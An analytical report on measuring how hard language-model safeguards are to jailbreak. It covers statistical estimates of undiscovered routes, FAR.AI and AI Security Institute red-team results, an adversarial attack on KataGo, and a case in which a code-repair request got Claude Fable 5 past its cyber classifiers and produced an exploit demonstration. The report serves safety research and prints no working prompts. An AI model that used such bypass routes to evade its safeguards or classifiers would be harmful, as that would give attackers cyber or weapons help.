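Successful jailbreaks also go unreported. OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders who find certain jailbreaks, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that participants in the companies' programs for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons must sign agreements not to disclose what they find. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. Several other developers exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programs. Researchers may also stay silent because trying to get harmful answers breaks the developer's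 rules of use. This secrecy makes the time from release to the first publicly reported jailbreak longer than the time to the first actual one.

Other incentives shorten this time. Most of the named claimants in the table sell security products or testing, and a jailbreak on release day is good advertising. The first group to announce gets the most attention, so a claimant has a reason to publish before checking the answers carefully. Checking matters because an answer that is not a plain refusal often still fails to give the harmful help requested, as Huang and colleagues found. A commercial interest does not make a claim false, and developers have the opposite interest. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers grade the reports they receive by their own, often unpublished, standards and gain from rating them as minor.

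### How long a search should take

Even with honest reporting and a clear release date, the lag depends on how many people are looking. Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and people make r attempts an hour. Let m be the average number of attempts needed for the first success. The search always takes at least one attempt. With probability 1 − p that attempt fails, and the search is back where it began, with another m attempts to go on average. So

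m = 1 + (1 − p) × m,

which gives m = 1/p. At r attempts an hour, the expected wait in hours is

1 / (p × r).

If p is 10^-5, the first success takes 100,000 attempts on average. One tester who makes 20 attempts an hour waits 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. If 100,000 users make one attempt each per hour, they wait one hour.

The 5,000 hours happen to match the time that testers spent on GPT-5 before its release. With these illustrative values, that much testing would have a 37% chance of finding nothing at all, since (1 − 10^-5)^100,000 is about 0.37. Long testing before release is therefore compatible with a jailbreak on the first day, and the jailbreak does not prove that the testers were careless. (GPT-5's testers may well have found jailbreaks of their own. SC Media gives their hours but not their results.)

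The lag shows only the product of p and r. An average wait of 24 hours could mean that one tester makes 20 attempts an hour with a success rate of one in 480, or that 100,000 users each make one attempt an hour with a success rate of one in 2.4 million. An attempt in the second case is 5,000 times less likely to succeed. A developer could therefore make its new model ten times harder to jailbreak and see no change in the lag if the launch attracted ten times as many attempts an hour.

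Chance adds further uncertainty. When the average wait is one hour, the first success comes within about six minutes in a tenth of cases and takes more than 2.3 hours in another tenth. Estimating the average wait from a single observation is even less certain. If a first jailbreak arrives after 24 hours, the 95% confidence interval for the average wait runs from about six and a half hours to 39 days.

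Real searches also break the assumption that every attempt has the same chance:

- **Skill varies.** A hundred experts who each make 10 attempts an hour with a success rate of one in a thousand will find a jailbreak as quickly, on average, as the 100,000 users in the example. The first jailbreak may say little about what an ordinary user could do.
- **Attackers start with their best ideas.** If they first try whatever worked on the previous model, p is highest in the first few hours and falls afterwards. A model that survives the first day may then survive much longer than the formula predicts.
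- **People copy one another.** A thousand users who paste the same failed prompt have made far fewer than a thousand useful attempts.
- **Not every finder publishes.** If a fraction q of successful attempts leads to a public report, the expected wait for the first report is 1/(p × r × q). When only one in 20 does, a one-hour wait becomes 20 hours, before adding any time to write up the result.

### What follows from a short lag

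If a claimed jailbreak is real, a short time between release and the first jailbreak shows that people were making enough attempts, with a high enough chance of success, to find one quickly. If the developer had not changed the system since release, it also shows that the system shipped with that way around its safeguards. The chance of success here is the share of attackers' actual attempts that work, which can be much higher than the share of all possible inputs that would work.

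A short lag does not show that the technique was already known. With 100,000 attempts an hour, somebody could find a new one within hours. Showing that a technique was already known requires an older record of it. Tenable's technique against GPT-5 was similar to one that Microsoft researchers had described in 2024, according to Kumari, so in that case the general idea was older than the model. That conclusion rests on the 2024 research and would hold even if Tenable had needed a month.

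The weakness may be new. AIM Intelligence attributes its jailbreak to a change in Opus 4.6, which refused only 14% of one kind of legitimate research request, compared with about 60% before. If this is right, a change meant to make the model more helpful also created the weakness, and attackers found it almost at once. AIM Intelligence offers no test on the previous model that would confirm this.

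A jailbreak found soon after release is not necessarily dangerous. An alleged Fable 5 jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to the model within days of its launch, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe that jailbreak as narrow.

The time to a first jailbreak and the cost of finding one can also give opposite impressions of the same model. Fable 5 had a reputation for being jailbroken within days, yet it withstood the FAR.AI test that Grok 4.5 failed for under $300. Anthropic had withdrawn and redeployed Fable 5 in the meantime, so its safeguards may not have been identical. GPT-5.6 Sol also withstood FAR.AI's test, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that a universal jailbreak has gotten it to help with cyberattacks.

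### Records that would make lags comparable

To compare two lags, one needs to know how much searching each represents. Suppose model A falls after two hours and model B after ten days (the numbers are invented). By lag, A looks 120 times weaker. But if users made 200,000 attempts on A, while a single tester made 4,800 on B, then B fell after about a fortieth of the attempts. A useful record of a jailbreak would therefore contain:

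- the exact system, including the model version, classifiers, standing instructions and tools
- the dates when the finder first had access, found the jailbreak, told the developer and told the public
- the number of attempts, including failures, with the hours and money spent
- the earliest known record of the technique
- what the jailbreak unlocked, how often it worked, and who checked the answers

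Testers who find nothing should also file a record, such as "no jailbreak in 50,000 attempts", because leaving out failed attempts makes every system look weaker than it is. Including them lets researchers estimate p directly by dividing the number of successes by the number of attempts, although the estimate applies only to attackers with similar skills and methods.

Parts of such a system exist. The Frontier Model Forum's score for ease of discovery partly measures the effort needed to find a jailbreak. The score is zero if finding it takes very costly computing, privileged access or specialised infrastructure, and three if anyone can look the technique up. But a score from zero to three cannot replace a count of attempts. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum is collecting comments on the framework until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it in the meantime.

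Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them consistently and publish how often each model is jailbroken, how severe the jailbreaks are and how long they take to fix. Software security has had a similar body since 1988. These statistics would correct for much of the secrecy and self-grading, but a heavily attacked model would still look worse than one few people had tried to jailbreak, unless the clearinghouse also collected failed attempts.

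Testers can avoid the problem by fixing the amount of searching in advance. FAR.AI does this by comparing the cost of an attack under identical conditions. The security company Gray Swan reports how often a model fails within 15 attacks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The figure was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. These figures are for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model processes, not for jailbreaks. A low limit on searching can also make a system look safer than it is, since Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

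## How to estimate the routes nobody has found

When testers stop searching, they don't know how many routes they have missed. The proofs about prompts and filters give reasons to expect some, but not a way to estimate how many. Other fields have methods for the same problem. If no patient in a drug trial has a particular side effect, researchers can still put an upper limit on how common it is likely to be, and ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake without catching them all. Testers can use these methods on jailbreaks, but the methods assume that later inputs will resemble the ones in the test. This assumption often fails because attackers choose their inputs.

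### When a test finds nothing

Suppose testers send a system 3,000 randomly chosen requests and none gets a harmful answer. If each request has a chance p of succeeding, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. At the usual 95% level, the largest p that remains plausible is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 failures, the upper bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The true rate may be anywhere from zero to that bound, and at the bound, 10 million similar requests would produce 10,000 harmful answers. The testers would need 30 million failures in a row to lower the bound to one success in 10 million.

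The attempts also have to be independent. If the 3,000 requests were 30 ideas in 100 wordings each, and all the wordings of an idea succeeded or failed together, the test would count as only 30 attempts, and the upper bound would be about 10%.

FAR.AI used the rule of three in July 2026, when it tested models from four developers. Its toolkit, described in the *AI Security Leaderboard*, combines 67 building blocks into more than 10^8 possible attacks. The testers drew 1,000 of these at random, and none was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule, up to 0.3% of the possible attacks, or about 300,000, could still be universal.

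FAR.AI converts this bound into a dollar cost. If three in every 1,000 attacks worked, an attacker drawing at random would try about 333 before finding one, which FAR.AI estimates would cost about $14,200. It therefore reports that a universal jailbreak, if one exists, would cost at least that much to find this way. But the figure depends on how long FAR.AI searched, not on how strong the safeguards are. Grok 4.5's safeguards against biological misuse get the same figure as Fable 5's because the random search found nothing in either case. If FAR.AI had drawn 10,000 attacks and still found nothing, the same formula would have given about $142,000 for the same models.

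A test can also find nothing because the grader misses successful attacks. FAR.AI's automated graders missed 23.6% of the answers that human reviewers counted as jailbreaks. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% that FAR.AI requires of a universal jailbreak. In biology the graders missed 33%, so an attack that always worked would score only about 67%. The misses cannot be spread quite that evenly, since ten attacks reached 75% in biology against the older Grok 4.3, but FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks are probably too low.

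FAR.AI argues that the misses do not change how the models rank. That is plausible for Grok and Gemini, where the reviewers could measure the graders' miss rate. The reviewers found no confirmed jailbreaks in their sample of 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the miss rate for these two models, the best protected, is unknown.

The rule of three is least reliable when attackers choose their inputs. FAR.AI also had an experienced red-teamer assemble 500 attacks from the same building blocks.

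| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 chosen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Expertise raised the success rate about 12-fold against Grok and 26-fold against Gemini, so we can infer little about what a skilled person would achieve from a bound based on random attacks. The expert's failure against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is better evidence of their strength than the random search. But FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which it describes as powerful but often more complex and expensive.

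Rohin Shah, a safety director at Google DeepMind, objected that the test was not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because jailbreaks differ in severity. That is fair, because FAR.AI did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. The test was no more comprehensive for the models that passed, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns that a model with no universal jailbreak in this test "is not certified secure". Adam Gleave of FAR.AI takes the results as a sign that good defences are possible, and the gap between the models supports this.

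### When two teams search the same system

If two teams search a system separately, the overlap between their results gives an estimate of what both have missed. Suppose team A finds 20 routes and team B finds 15, and 5 routes are on both lists. Team B has found a quarter of team A's routes. If it has also found a quarter of all the routes, its 15 are a quarter of the total:

N = (20 × 15) / 5 = 60.

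Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 different routes, so about 30 remain. Ecologists call this method capture–recapture. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check what share of a later catch is marked.

The estimate is rough because the teams shared so few routes. It would be 75 if they had shared 4 routes instead of 5, and 50 if they had shared 6. A standard correction for small numbers lowers the estimate from 60 to 55, and the 95% confidence interval runs from the 30 routes already found to about 83.

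The method assumes that team B is as likely to find a route that team A missed as one that team A found. In practice, jailbreakers read the same papers and forums, so two teams tend to find the same easy routes. Their lists then overlap more than the method assumes, and the estimate is too low. Suppose the system had another 940 routes that were too hard for either team. Neither list would change, and the estimate would still be 60. It covers only the routes that these teams had some chance of finding, and an attacker with a new technique may find others.

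FAR.AI's results show how strong this effect can be. For Grok and Gemini, random attacks and the expert's attacks did best in the same areas of misuse, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would be perfect agreement). The *AI Security Leaderboard* concludes that the expert made attacks on the same weak points more effective rather than finding new ones. Two searches that concentrate on the same weak points are not independent, so an estimate based on their overlap would be too low.

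The estimate can also be too high. If team A tries only disguised text and team B only long conversations, they will share few routes even if together they have found nearly all of them. They will also share few if the developer fixes team A's routes before team B starts, because team B can no longer find them. Developers often work this way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that four private organisations tested the model's safeguards for more than a month while OpenAI improved the safeguards in response. That is a sensible way to fix a product, but a valid estimate requires the teams to attack an unchanged copy.

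The teams also have to agree beforehand on what counts as the same route. Two people almost never write exactly the same prompt, so counting every wording separately would put the overlap close to zero and make the estimate enormous. The teams would have to count techniques instead, and decide how broadly to define one.

FAR.AI had to settle a similar question when it calculated the cost of jailbreaks. It checks how many building blocks two successful attacks share and gives less weight to near-duplicates. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a cost of $24 for a jailbreak of Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards, which is the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The full technical report gives a more careful estimate of $206, which accounts for near-duplicates and the cost of confirming that an attack works reliably.

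### Forecasting from near misses

Both methods treat an attempt as either a success or a failure. But a prompt that gets a refusal on one try might get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. It uses the prompts that came closest to working to predict how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set would be to get a harmful answer.

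Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that, for large enough n,

−log Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k),

where C and k are positive constants. They estimate these constants from the ten prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities in the test.

For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of working, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance (the numbers are invented). These chances are 10^−6 and 10^−4, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. According to the formula, it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. One prompt in 10,000 should therefore have at least a 10^−2.67 chance, or about one in 460, and one in 100,000 should have at least a chance of about one in 60. Testers could predict this from 1,000 prompts even if none of them had produced a harmful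 answer in ordinary use.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, an AI model wrote 100,000 prompts. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the prompts instead of only the most dangerous ones, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

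Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little compute to calculate. A real answer could give the same information in many ways. In a smaller test, the researchers accepted any answer that contained a key term, and in 75% of cases they correctly forecast whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

The method also shows that many prompts, each unlikely to work, can add up to a serious risk. If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-100,000 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 63%.

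A tester who counts a prompt as a route only if it works at least half the time would find no routes here, even though the system will probably give a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues found in their own data that the combined risk could be high even when no single prompt was likely to work.

Attackers can defeat this method too. It assumes that the prompts people use after release come from the same source as those in the test, and Jones and colleagues warn that real adversaries may adapt their prompts to the model. They also had two Claude models write the prompts. In one example, the danger of the worst prompt rose faster with the number of prompts when the stronger model wrote them, so the curve depends on the attacker as well as on the model under attack. Someone who keeps altering the most promising prompt is no longer drawing prompts from the tested source.

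Similar forecasts work better for ordinary users, who mostly aren't trying to get around safeguards. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the model rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI predicted that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of the model's replies would break its rules on harassment. To check the method, it simulated GPT-5.5, whose real record it already knew, and the predictions were typically off by a factor of only 1.2.

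### How long skilled attackers take

None of these estimates covers attackers who adapt, so developers also ask skilled people, such as Davies's team at the UK's AI Security Institute, to attack their systems. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the rise in the team's search time, from ten minutes to seven hours, as a roughly 40-fold improvement. The ten-minute attack was already public, so part of the increase may come from having to develop a new attack instead of reusing an old one.

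The Institute's later results come from OpenAI's own accounts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that the Institute developed a universal jailbreak for that model's cyber safeguards in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model takes many steps on its own. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but it set up the Institute's test version incorrectly, so the Institute could not check whether the final version was any better.

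The Institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in the cyber domain in every round of testing up to launch. OpenAI says that they often took only hours to develop, and that the jailbroken model seemed to keep its full ability on public tests of hacking skill. OpenAI worked to fix each one, but the Institute expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

| System | Who searched | Special access | Effort | Universal jailbreaks |
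|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two unnamed models | AI Security Institute | Not stated | About 10 minutes | Yes |
| Model released six months later | AI Security Institute | Not stated | Over 7 hours | Yes |
| GPT-5.5, cyber | AI Security Institute | Not stated | 6 hours | Yes |
| GPT-5.6, cyber | AI Security Institute | The monitor's reasoning, the exact policy and live classifier results | Often hours | Yes, in every round |
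| GPT-5.6, cyber | OpenAI's automated search | The developer's own | Over 700,000 GPU hours | Yes, before fixes |

If search times had risen another 40-fold after the seven-hour model, a jailbreak would now take about 280 hours. The figures for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 are far lower, but they don't show that progress has stopped. The Institute's testers on GPT-5.6 could see which classifier had flagged an attempt and read the monitoring model's reasoning about it, which an ordinary attacker can't do. Davies also says that his team develops more sophisticated attacks each time defenders make progress, so a steady search time could mean that safeguards and attackers are improving at about the same rate.

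OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 was far larger. It used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a powerful AI chip, or about 80 years on a single chip. OpenAI tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of computer security tasks. With the blocking safeguards off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% of the tasks at first, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

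That zero applies to a single attack that OpenAI had already studied and used to guide its repairs. The rule of three doesn't apply here, because the attack was not a random sample of what people might try next. OpenAI writes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that it aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort.

In Anthropic's trials of its Constitutional Classifiers, the result depended heavily on the kind of search. Anthropic trains these classifiers on examples generated from a written list of what is allowed and forbidden. In the first trial, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and nobody found one method that got full answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype blocked too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a more usable version, and after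 about 3,700 hours of attempts, one participant had found a universal jailbreak.

If we count each hour as one independent attempt, the first trial gives an upper bound of about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. The second trial's rate of one per 3,700 hours is consistent with that, though the trials tested different versions. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that an automated search had succeeded against safeguards that human testers had fully defeated only once in more than 3,700 hours. The human trials gave a fair idea of what more people using similar methods would find, but not of what an automated search would find.

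### A hidden weakness in a Go program

An older case shows how long a system can perform well with a serious weakness that nobody has noticed. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than the best human players, learned mainly by playing millions of games against itself. Strong players had used it for years by 2022, when Adam Gleave, Kellin Pelrine and others, some of whom later worked on the *AI Security Leaderboard*, trained another program solely to beat it.

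Their program eventually won more than 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that was playing at a superhuman level. It won by luring KataGo into surrounding some of its opponent's stones with a large ring, rather than by playing Go well. KataGo did not respond to the danger to the ring until it was too late. Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. The weakness existed before the researchers looked for it, because they attacked a copy of KataGo that could not change during the attack.

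A test against ordinary strong players, however long, would have given a very low estimate of how often KataGo could lose this way. Such players rarely create the necessary position, because aiming for it is a poor plan against a competent opponent. The attacking program reached it in almost every game because it had learned that KataGo failed there.

KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by training the program on examples of the attack, which helped against the original attack. In 2024 a group that again included Gleave and Pelrine tested this defence and two others, and newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one. In capture–recapture terms, the developers had removed some known routes, but many closely related ones remained.

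Go is a much simpler setting than conversation, with exact rules and a clear winner, so the weakness should have been easier to fix than a jailbreak. But a Go program cannot refuse to play a suspicious opponent, whereas a chatbot's developer can add classifiers, close accounts and limit access.

### Rising costs and remaining routes

The measured searches suggest that some safeguards have become much harder to defeat, but that skilled attackers with enough time and access still defeat them. Whether the extra effort protects anyone depends on who is attacking and what they need. At an illustrative rate of $200 an hour, six hours of expert work costs $1,200, which would stop many casual users but not a well-funded group. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, others can copy it for almost nothing until the developer notices and fixes it.

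Real attackers also risk losing their accounts, which official testers usually do not. OpenAI says it may restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly ask for dangerous help, so an attacker whose search takes thousands of attempts may need many accounts and leave a long record of failures. Search times from official tests don't include this difficulty, although the special access that testers get has the opposite effect.

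Most of the undiscovered routes may be too narrow to be much use. OpenAI points out that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If an attacker needed a new jailbreak for each of 100 exchanges, and each worked 90% of the time, the chance that all 100 would work is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. Attackers can retry after a failure, so their real chances are better, but each retry takes time and may attract attention. One universal jailbreak would remove most of this difficulty, so it is more useful to estimate the undiscovered universal routes than all the undiscovered routes together.

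Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. How much a fix helps depends on how many similar jailbreaks remain. If a system had 60 universal routes, all equally easy to find, fixing 30 would double the average time to find the next one, and fixing 57 would make it 20 times as long. If the system had 300,000 and each repair removed only one, fixing 30 would make no noticeable difference. A good repair can remove a whole family of routes at once, but KataGo's developers found that a repair may also leave close variants of the original attack working.

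Testers could learn which of these situations they are in by timing each round of search. The attackers would need similar skill and the same access every time, and the developer could change nothing between rounds except to make repairs. If search times rose steeply with each round, the repairs would be using up the routes these attackers could find. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports universal jailbreaks in every round but not how long each round took. The repeated successes suggest that many routes remained or that the repairs were too narrow, and the times would show whether the search was at least getting harder.

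## The Claude Fable 5 case of June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic repaired a reported weakness in Claude Fable 5 while a US government order kept the model off the market. A request for ordinary code repair had got around the safeguards by leading the model to identify software flaws. More is public about this case than about most jailbreaks, though much of it comes from Anthropic. The case offers a chance to examine which ways around the safeguards existed before release in one real system, and what honest users lose when a developer blocks a kind of request they need for their work.

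### From release to suspension and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had by then spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had also doubled the number of people working on those safeguards in the month before launch.

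Researchers at Amazon then found the code-repair technique, and their report reached US officials within days. CNAS, a Washington think tank, adds in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) cites a Politico report that the administration asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

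At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred any foreign national from accessing either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to CNAS, the US government had never before used such powers to restrict an AI model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a software developer who had set a script to call Fable 5 about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 pm.

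On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, which according to Bove included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

### What the researchers obtained

The most detailed outside account is Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by the company's founder, Katie Moussouris. She helped write the international standards for reporting software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic privately sent her the researchers' report before the directive. She says the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked for repairs and then, through several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that test whether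 the repairs work.

Anthropic describes the output differently, saying that Fable 5 identified a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code demonstrating how to exploit one. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a script that tests a patch may run the attack that the patch should stop. Such a script would also work as an attack on any computer without the patch.

Anthropic tried to reproduce the results on other models and found that three less capable ones, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also tested five Claude models (including the small Haiku 4.5), two GPT models and Kimi K2.7 on the single exploit demonstration, and all eight could produce it. If these results are right, the Amazon researchers' findings gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere.

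But the comparison covers only what the researchers obtained with the technique, which might have obtained more. If every student gets full marks in an easy exam, the results don't show who is best. To find out how much of Mythos 5's ability the technique could release, someone would have to try it on code with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but describes no test on harder code.

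### The government's concern and the replies to it

The government has put little of its reasoning on record. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern and that officials offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The law firm Greenberg Traurig repeats this in its note on the directive but relies on Anthropic's account. According to CNAS, the administration described the problem as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". Bove reports that officials feared hostile actors could bypass the guardrails, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote of two weeks' work to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. None of these statements indicates how much harm officials expected from this technique.

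Their concern had some basis, though. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards, so any bypass could expose some of that ability. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* calls the bypass minor at most, while acknowledging very limited knowledge of the details. It also quotes a claim that the US National Security Agency used Mythos to break into classified systems "not in weeks, but in hours".

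The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. CNAS writes that the order came when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Relations between the company and the government were already poor, because the Department of Defense had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The strength of the government's response is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the jailbreak was.

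Anthropic called the bypass "narrow" and "non-universal" and objected to the order on principle. It argued that every safeguard in the industry has some narrow jailbreaks, so a government that recalled models for having one would halt nearly all new releases. This argument is sound but limited. If nearly every system ships with some way around its safeguards, the existence of one cannot justify withdrawing one system and not another. But a sufficiently harmful jailbreak could still justify a withdrawal, and Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

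Moussouris rejects the word "bypass". She argues that people who defend software need a model to find a fault, repair it and test the repair, and that Fable 5 did this. She called it "the model working as intended" in a remark to The Atlantic that Willison quotes. Kahn (2026) reports a milder version of her view, in which the technique was easy but the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk that attackers would use it.

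She is the best outside witness in the case. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her, and she serves on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. But Anthropic chose her and gave her the report, and she believes she was the only outside expert to have read it. More than a hundred security experts called on the government to withdraw the order, according to Techzine. They had not read the report, so their appeal is weak evidence about this technique, though it is good evidence of what the profession thinks about such controls.

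Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the repair. Anthropic says they agree that both versions are "extraordinarily strong". Their agreement would be strong evidence, because their department had restricted the model, but Anthropic is the one reporting it, and it doesn't give the number of tests or their results.

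| Claim | Who makes it | Support from others |
|---|---|---|
| The bypass only involved routine defensive work | Anthropic | Moussouris, who read the report |
| Three less capable models found the same flaws | Anthropic | None reported |
| All eight models tested reproduced the exploit demonstration | Anthropic | None reported |
| CAISI considers the safeguards extraordinarily strong | Anthropic | None reported |
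| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic | None reported |
| Nobody had found a universal jailbreak by 30 June | Anthropic | FAR.AI found none in July, after the repair |

Citing Anthropic's own documentation for the model, CNAS reports that the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours, then extended it within days to long tasks in which the model acts over many steps. CNAS does not say how many kinds of harmful request the jailbreak unlocked, so it may not have been universal. It could still be more useful to an attacker than the code-repair request because it keeps working through a long task. The test in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is independent of Anthropic, but it covers the safeguards of late July, not those of 9 June.

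### How old the route was

Fable 5 very probably shipped with this way around its safeguards. The researchers had their result within three days of release, and the only classifier change Anthropic describes came after the directive. Unless Anthropic made an earlier change that it has not mentioned, the same request would have worked on 9 June. Nobody has published how often the request worked, so it can't be judged against a standard such as success in half of all attempts. If Moussouris is right that the request defeated no safeguard, it should not count as a way around one.

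Fable 5 almost certainly had the capability before Anthropic added the safeguard. Anthropic could test this directly by giving the same code to the model as it was before refusal training, but it has not reported doing so. However, several earlier models could do the same work, and Fable 5 is unlikely to have acquired the skill only when Anthropic added its protections. The model's success can also be explained without a hidden non-robust feature, because repairing a fault requires first locating it.

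It is harder to decide whether people already knew the technique. Programmers had been asking models to repair code for years, so the request itself was well known, but no public account mentions anyone using it to get past a safeguard before the Amazon researchers did. Anthropic's own testers may have tried it before release and thought the result harmless, but the company has not said so.

The answer to whether a known technique worked on release day without adaptation depends on the same choice. If the technique is asking for a repair, it worked unadapted, apart from the manual steps that turned the output into test scripts. If the technique is using a repair request to evade a classifier, there is no evidence that anyone knew of it beforehand. (The claim that someone else bypassed Fable 5's cyber safeguards within days of release comes with too little detail to ask these questions about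 it.)

### What the safety margin blocks

After restoring access, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should and should not block. It sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, breaking into systems to test them, finding flaws that other models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
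| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Repairing simple or already identified flaws, debugging | Allow, with some blocked by mistake |

A developer might deliberately block the probably harmless requests in the safety margin because this makes the classifier harder to evade. Suppose a classifier scores every request from 0 (clearly harmless) to 100 (clearly harmful) and blocks everything that scores 50 or more. If a harmful request scores 90, an attacker has to find a rewording that lowers its score by more than 40 points. If the developer starts blocking at 30 instead, the rewording has to lower the score by more than 60 points, so many tricks that used to work will fail. However, the classifier now also blocks every harmless request that scores between 30 and 50. Anthropic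 made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users.

Anthropic places the Amazon researchers' technique inside this margin, but its own categories only partly support that. It classes requests for repairs as benign and flaws that other models can find as low-risk. But it also lists exploit development as high-risk and says that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, and in one case the technique produced code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic can reply that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. That is a good reason to think that the demonstration did little harm, but not that the classifier worked as designed.

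A wide margin blocks more harmless requests, which also increases the number of things that people can call a jailbreak. If Anthropic had allowed all simple flaw-finding, the researchers would have received the same output, and nobody would have reported a bypass. Comparing the number of jailbreaks in two products is therefore misleading unless both developers block roughly the same kinds of requests.

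### The cost of closing the route

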